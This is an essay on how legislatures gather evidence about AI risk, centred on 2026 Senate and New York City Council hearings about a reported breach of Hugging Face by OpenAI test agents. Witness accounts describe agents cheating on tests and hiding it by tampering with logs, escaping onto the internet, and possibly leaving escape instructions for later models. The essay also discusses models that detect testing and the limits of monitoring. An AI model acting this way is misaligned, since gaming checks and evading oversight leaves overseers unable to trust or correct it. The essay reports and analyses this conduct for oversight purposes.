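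One model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors discuss disputed points repeatedly instead of voting, and when they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in words tied to numerical ranges. "Likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66%. Reports can also set out alternative interpretations, and the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments. If AI panels did the same, legislators would no longer have to guess what "some experts consider it likely" meant.

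The IPCC has government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which is a less attractive model. In 2014, delegates removed figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer countries. The figures stayed in the full report, which fewer politicians read. The UN's AI panel avoided this problem by keeping control of its own text.

NeurIPS would have little trouble with governments, but it depends heavily on industry. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help fund the conference, employ many of its attendees and have a presence in its leadership. He thinks it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand one paper to somebody else, but a rule for frontier AI could affect the employers of thousands of attendees at once.

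Conference attendees are not a random sample of experts either, and many who know a great deal about training models know very little about biological weapons or labour markets. NeurIPS could handle both problems better by publishing agreement with each statement separately for company employees, company-funded researchers, and everyone else, and by showing how specialists in the subject answered. If 90% of company employees and 40% of other respondents agreed that a safety test was adequate, legislators would learn far more from the gap than from the average.

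## Invitation and subpoena compared: the Senate and New York hearings of autumn 2026

Legislators can learn little about a particular accident from an average. They need someone who saw it happen or has read the records. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI took days to find out.

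Two hearings that autumn dealt with the breach and how the law should address such incidents. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee relied on invitations to get witnesses. Five days later the New York City Council used subpoenas and the threat of them. It is easier to see what compulsion added because witnesses testified under oath at both hearings and Kokotajlo appeared at both.

### The Senate's invitation to Sam Altman

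Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing for a homeland security subcommittee, said he had invited Sam Altman and that Altman had declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived the Friday before the hearing (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). That gave Altman five days, including a weekend. Jensen Huang had 27 days to prepare for his House interview, so OpenAI's complaint was fair. But the spokesperson's statement, as Roll Call quotes it, didn't offer another date or another witness.

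The spokesperson pointed instead to "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Some members may well have learned a lot from those meetings, but the public has no transcript of them.

Hawley alone probably could not have forced Altman to come. The chair of the full committee, Rand Paul, could have issued a subpoena without the Democrats' consent, but he had blocked the "kill switch" bill two weeks earlier. The committee does not appear to have issued one.

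None of the five witnesses who accepted worked for a company that builds frontier models. They were Kokotajlo; Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which does similar work; a law professor; and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm.

Even so, the senators heard a detailed account of the breach. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

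Painter could not speak for OpenAI's managers, so senators had nobody to ask about who had approved the test or what staff did in the hours after they noticed the breach.

### How New York got four companies to testify

Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, wrote to the heads of five AI companies in mid-September, according to *New York City Council subpoenas Musk’s SpaceXAI over AI safety* (Stan, 2026). Only Meta accepted. Google and Anthropic declined by the deadline of Friday 25 September. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, ready to serve from 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic late that night.

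The fifth company, SpaceXAI, did not answer, so Menin subpoenaed it on the Monday. SpaceXAI formed when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI.

The threat worked even though Menin had never issued a subpoena. A month earlier, Tissera (2026) had noted in *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* that she often spoke of strengthening the Council's oversight but had not used the power in her eight months as speaker. That same week, the mayor's administration declined to appear at a Council hearing on a property tax. The AI companies could have bet that Menin was bluffing again. Perhaps they decided that a headline about defying a subpoena would hurt them more than sending a policy director to New York for a day.

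The Council let each company choose its witness. The job titles in the table come from the speaker's office, as reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). The table also includes SpaceXAI's later witness.

| Company | How it came to testify | Witness | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Accepted the invitation | Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation | Policy |
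| Google | Declined, then agreed under threat | Alice Friend, a global director of technology policy | Policy |
| OpenAI | Agreed under threat | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations | Policy |
| Anthropic | Declined, then agreed under threat | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team | Research |
| SpaceXAI | Missed the hearing despite a subpoena, came 11 days later | Gabriela Castillo Madrid, senior manager of global government affairs | Government relations |

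Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was the exception. His team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, so he could have described particular tests from first-hand knowledge. The other four had jobs that involve explaining a company to governments. They probably knew the Council's bills better than any engineer would, which was useful because the hearing covered ten of them, but they were much less likely to know how a safety test had gone.

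### Why subpoena people who want to talk?

Three former insiders also testified on 5 October. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, testified voluntarily and in person. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *At NYC’s AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control*).

Both men were already willing to speak. Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate the week before, and Turner had published an essay in July on why he left. The Council does not seem to have explained the subpoenas publicly, but the most likely reason was to protect the men by giving them a defence if OpenAI or Google sued. Kokotajlo's non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI still bound him, and Turner wanted to describe internal negotiations at Google. Menin had also said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected", and had invited current and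 former staff to come forward openly or in confidence.

The subpoenas may have given less protection than they appeared to. States and cities generally cannot compel testimony from witnesses outside the state. If Kokotajlo and Turner were in California when they testified by video, a company could argue that they were free to ignore the subpoena and so had spoken voluntarily. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court. A committee that wants to protect a remote witness could avoid the problem by paying for the witness to travel to the state and serving the subpoena there.

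A friendly subpoena is useful when a witness reveals something that a contract would otherwise have barred them from disclosing. Turner told the Council that he had tried to change a deal between Google and the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed the deal before they had finished reading. The account is specific enough for Google's records to confirm or refute, but Turner had already given it in his July essay without a subpoena, so the Council mainly got him to repeat it under oath.

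A subpoena might have been more useful to Coxon than to the other two witnesses, because he had left Anthropic only weeks earlier and his knowledge was more recent. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at the companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore".

### Did the subpoena change what Kokotajlo said?

Kokotajlo published the text of his five-minute Senate talk, and Gioino (2026) quoted his New York testimony at some length in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Kokotajlo discussed mostly the same topics in both. "Misaligned" AI here means systems that pursue goals other than the ones people gave them.

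| Subject | Senate, by invitation | New York, under subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| The science of aligning AI | "more like psychology than engineering" | The same words |
| Safety fixes | "duct tape that will fall off later" | The same words |
| Noticing misaligned AI | Ability "on track to decrease dramatically" | Ability "already quite poor" and getting worse |
| The agents' safety scores before the breach | "Apparently" reasonable-looking | Reasonable-looking |
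| How long OpenAI took to find out | Not in the talk | "It took days" |

He sounded slightly more certain in New York, where he dropped "apparently" and described the ability to notice problems as already poor. But he was speaking more loosely there, and people often drop qualifications when they repeat themselves. The one fact he added, that the agents spent four days roaming the internet, was already public. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) had reported it in August.

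The subpoena seems to have made no difference to what Kokotajlo said, which is unsurprising. He had risked about $2 million to stay free to criticise OpenAI, so fear was not holding back his opinions. He had also left the company in 2024 and had no inside knowledge of the 2026 breach that a subpoena could have compelled him to disclose.

Kokotajlo's testimony alone can't show how a subpoena would affect other witnesses. Press reports quote only parts of the New York session, so he may have answered some question more fully there than in Washington. He is also close to the worst test case for subpoenas. A better one would be a current employee who will speak only under subpoena, but neither hearing had a current employee who was willing to criticise an employer.

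### "I don't know" as an answer about catastrophe

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). None gave a number. Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", then added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control, and Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

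The question was partly to blame. It didn't specify a type of harm or a period, and it confused two senses of risk, since "the worst case" could call for an estimate of the damage or of its probability. A careful scientist might have needed a minute just to ask which one Menin wanted.

The answer "I don't know" may also have been true. The two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument, so a policy director at one company could hardly settle the question in testimony.

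But people who don't know can still give a range, and people often forecast events that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The comparison helps more with damage than with likelihood. An insurer can estimate what a bomb in a particular building would cost without knowing whether anyone will plant one. Likelihood is harder to estimate for AI than for terrorism, which at least has a record of past attacks. Still, a company could have answered half of Menin's question by describing one accident and estimating its cost.

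Some people in the industry do give probabilities. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly put the chance that AI would go very badly at 25%. Graham could disagree with Amodei's figure, but Anthropic could not easily have maintained that nobody could give one.

Dwyer's second claim, that the percentage doesn't matter, is weaker than the first. The percentage may not matter to a company that has already promised to avoid any serious risk, but it matters to a legislator with ten bills to weigh. Suppose an accident would cost $500 billion, and a law requiring outside tests would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of the accident. If that chance is 1%, the law prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion, which is less than its cost. If the chance is 20%, the law prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, five times its cost.

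OpenAI can't really avoid making an estimate either. To decide that the case for a model is "extremely strong", somebody at the company has to judge how likely the case is to be wrong and decide what likelihood is acceptable, though they may never write it as a percentage.

The answer looks like honest uncertainty followed by evasion. Dwyer had good reasons to evade. A figure of 1% would have sounded complacent a few months after the breach, and 20% would have appeared in lawsuits and arguments for regulation. A group of legal campaigners had sued OpenAI over Hugging Face the day before the Senate hearing.

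Members could have separated the two with a follow-up. They could have asked for a range or, better, used Dwyer's own standard: "Did OpenAI have an extremely strong case that it could control the agents that attacked Hugging Face? Who wrote it, and may we read it?" Whether such a document exists is a factual question, and a policy director who didn't know the answer could name someone who did.

Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, an elected watchdog over city government, took a cleverer approach by asking the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against and why (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS*, 2026). His question resembles the comparative one in Wolitzky's example of the seller with two goods.

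The resemblance fails at the important point because the companies, unlike the seller, have a stake in the answer. According to the press release, lawmakers should aim for whatever guardrail the companies name. A company that realizes this will name one it could easily live with. Williams might have learned more by asking which of two equally expensive bills would prevent more accidents, since the companies would have had less reason to lie.

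### The former insiders' estimates

The three former insiders were much more willing to give odds, but they were not estimating the same thing.

| Witness | Estimate | What it refers to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control of AI "on the current path" | None reported |
| Turner | "Roughly one in three" | An AI takeover | None reported |
| Kokotajlo (to the Senate) | About 50% | Companies automate AI research | End of 2028 |

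Kokotajlo's figure is not an estimate of catastrophe, though a reader who saw the three figures side by side could easily mistake it for one. Coxon's applies only if companies and governments carry on as they are, and he also told the Council that AI could do enormous good. The Council couldn't meaningfully average these figures.

Each witness gave reasons to worry, but those reasons don't support a particular probability. Kokotajlo told senators that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test shows less than it used to. He also said that researchers were losing the ability to follow the systems' written reasoning, and that the systems were getting better at hacking and so at hiding evidence. If he is right, the danger is growing, but from the same trends one person could put the probability at 10% and another at 60%. Turner's story about the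 Pentagon contract is evidence of how Google makes decisions, but little evidence of whether an AI system will seize power.

All three had quit at least partly over how their companies behaved, so we can't assume they were typical of lab researchers. The Council would have learned more if it had questioned the companies about the three witnesses' factual claims on the same day. Coxon said staff no longer checked AI-written code carefully. The share of such code that a person reads before a company uses it bears on the risk. Graham, who still worked at Anthropic, could have given that company's figure or agreed to find out.

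### SpaceXAI's refusal, and what a city can compel

SpaceXAI sent nobody on 5 October, although the subpoena had ordered Musk or another representative to testify. Menin called the absence a "direct violation" and said the Council would go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The company had agreed to appear by 13 October and testified on 16 October, 18 days after Menin issued the subpoena.

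The Council prevailed in the dispute over attendance but learned very little from the testimony. Castillo Madrid, SpaceXAI's government affairs manager, faced questions about Devin Kim, who says the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. She said under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Her answer may be true, but like Huang's "I do not recall", it is nearly impossible to disprove.

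Menin told Castillo Madrid that Grok had produced a sexualised image of Menin within seconds, and asked how it had got past the company's controls. Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into it. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, complained that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026) and said the committee was preparing follow-up letters.

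Kim gave the most useful number of the day when he testified that only three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Kim has a grievance, and the figure may have changed since he left. But if the figure is wrong, the company could refute it with a staff list, and members can take into account whether it does.

By accepting "another representative", the Council allowed SpaceXAI to send someone who knew nothing about the subjects the Council cared about. US civil courts address this problem by letting one side in a lawsuit list the topics it wants to ask a company about. The company must then choose a witness and brief that person on those topics as fully as it reasonably can. A council could write the same demand into its subpoena. A witness who then said "I was unaware" would be admitting that the company had not prepared them.

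A city also has less power to enforce a subpoena than Congress does. The Council can't punish a company itself and has to ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to order compliance. Under the state's general rule for subpoenas issued outside the courts, the judge can also impose costs of up to $50, a penalty of up to $50, and any damages. A company risks serious punishment only if it defies the judge's order, so it can ignore the subpoena fairly cheaply and wait to see whether the city sues.

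It could also contest the subpoena's scope. The city charter lets the Council investigate the city's property, affairs and government, along with other matters within its powers. That clearly covers whether chatbots harm New Yorkers, but a judge might be less sure that it covers a test that went wrong on OpenAI's servers. SpaceXAI gave in before any judge ruled, so the next company to refuse can still raise the question.

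The city has one way to press companies to testify that doesn't depend on a court. Menin's main bill would ban companies from selling or deploying an AI system in New York until an outside body had validated it. A company that wants to influence the bill has a reason to turn up, whether or not the subpoena can be enforced. That probably explains some of the politeness on 5 October, when company witnesses said they were open to several of the Council's ideas.

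### The 23 questions from House Democrats

Members of a legislature's minority party have even less power than a city. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They wanted to know what had caused the summer's security incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent further incidents. Only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule such a hearing, according to *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026). The minority has a right to a day of its own witnesses, but only once the majority has called a hearing.

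Twenty-nine members also signed a letter giving OpenAI until 24 August to answer 23 written questions. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. This is a much better question than most of those asked at either hearing, because OpenAI's logs should contain the answer and an outside investigator could therefore expose a false denial.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. It may have answered privately, but it had no legal duty to. A false answer might also have carried little legal risk because, as with the Insight Forums, no committee was asking.

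The questions were still good, and anyone with more power could have asked them. Hawley could have sent them to OpenAI with his invitation. Any New York council member could have asked Dwyer one of them when he testified under oath six weeks after the deadline. Dwyer might well have promised to check, but the promise would have been sworn, and the Council could have followed up on it.

### Outside evaluators as witnesses

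The fullest account of the breach at either hearing came from a witness who worked for neither OpenAI nor a rival. Evaluators from groups such as METR and Apollo Research examine models and incidents from inside the companies, then return to their own organisations. They have seen recent evidence that most academics and former employees have not, and their pay doesn't include shares in the companies they examine.

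Their main weakness as witnesses is that the company decides what they see. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several groups of rogue agents, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's systems. He said OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident, and that METR spent six days on the premises. Painter's figures could all be correct and still describe only the incident that OpenAI was most comfortable showing to outsiders.

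Both leading companies formalised this kind of access after the hearings. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto a report. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo and two other groups. These groups work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and control their own publications, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publishing.

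Anthropic likened the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them, but Anthropic gave METR its access and could presumably revoke it.

The limits on evaluators do different amounts of damage, depending on whether a legislator can tell that something is missing.

| Limit | What an outsider notices | What a committee can ask |
|---|---|---|
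| Redaction | A gap, if the report marks it | What kind of information was here, and can we read it in a closed session? |
| Delay | Nothing until publication | When did you finish the report, and who asked you to wait? |
| Narrow scope | Nothing | What did you ask to see that the company refused? |

A marked redaction is the least harmful restriction because readers can see the gap and suspect the worst, which gives the company some reason to redact sparingly. Limiting the scope of an evaluation is more dangerous because readers see no gap where evaluators were unable to investigate. Evaluators could reduce both problems by publishing a log of every redaction and refused request, with a brief note of the company's reason for each.

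Evaluators also have interests. They need the companies to let them back in, so they may phrase findings more gently than they otherwise would. At the Senate hearing, Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which is the kind of work Apollo does. Seven weeks later, Apollo was one of the four groups with an OpenAI agreement. The recommendation may be excellent, and Hobbhahn also gave testimony unwelcome to AI companies, including that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people can't read. But if Apollo or METR was already discussing access with OpenAI in September, senators should have heard about it before the testimony began. The disclosure question about promised jobs would have to be expanded to cover promised access.

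A subpoena could help an evaluator in the same way it could help a former employee, but the company could still end its arrangement with the evaluator afterwards. Congress could remove that threat by giving evaluators a legal right of access, as bank examiners have. Without that right, a committee could subpoena the unredacted report from the company rather than from the evaluator. The evaluator would then only need to confirm under oath that the report exists, when it was finished and how many passages the company removed.
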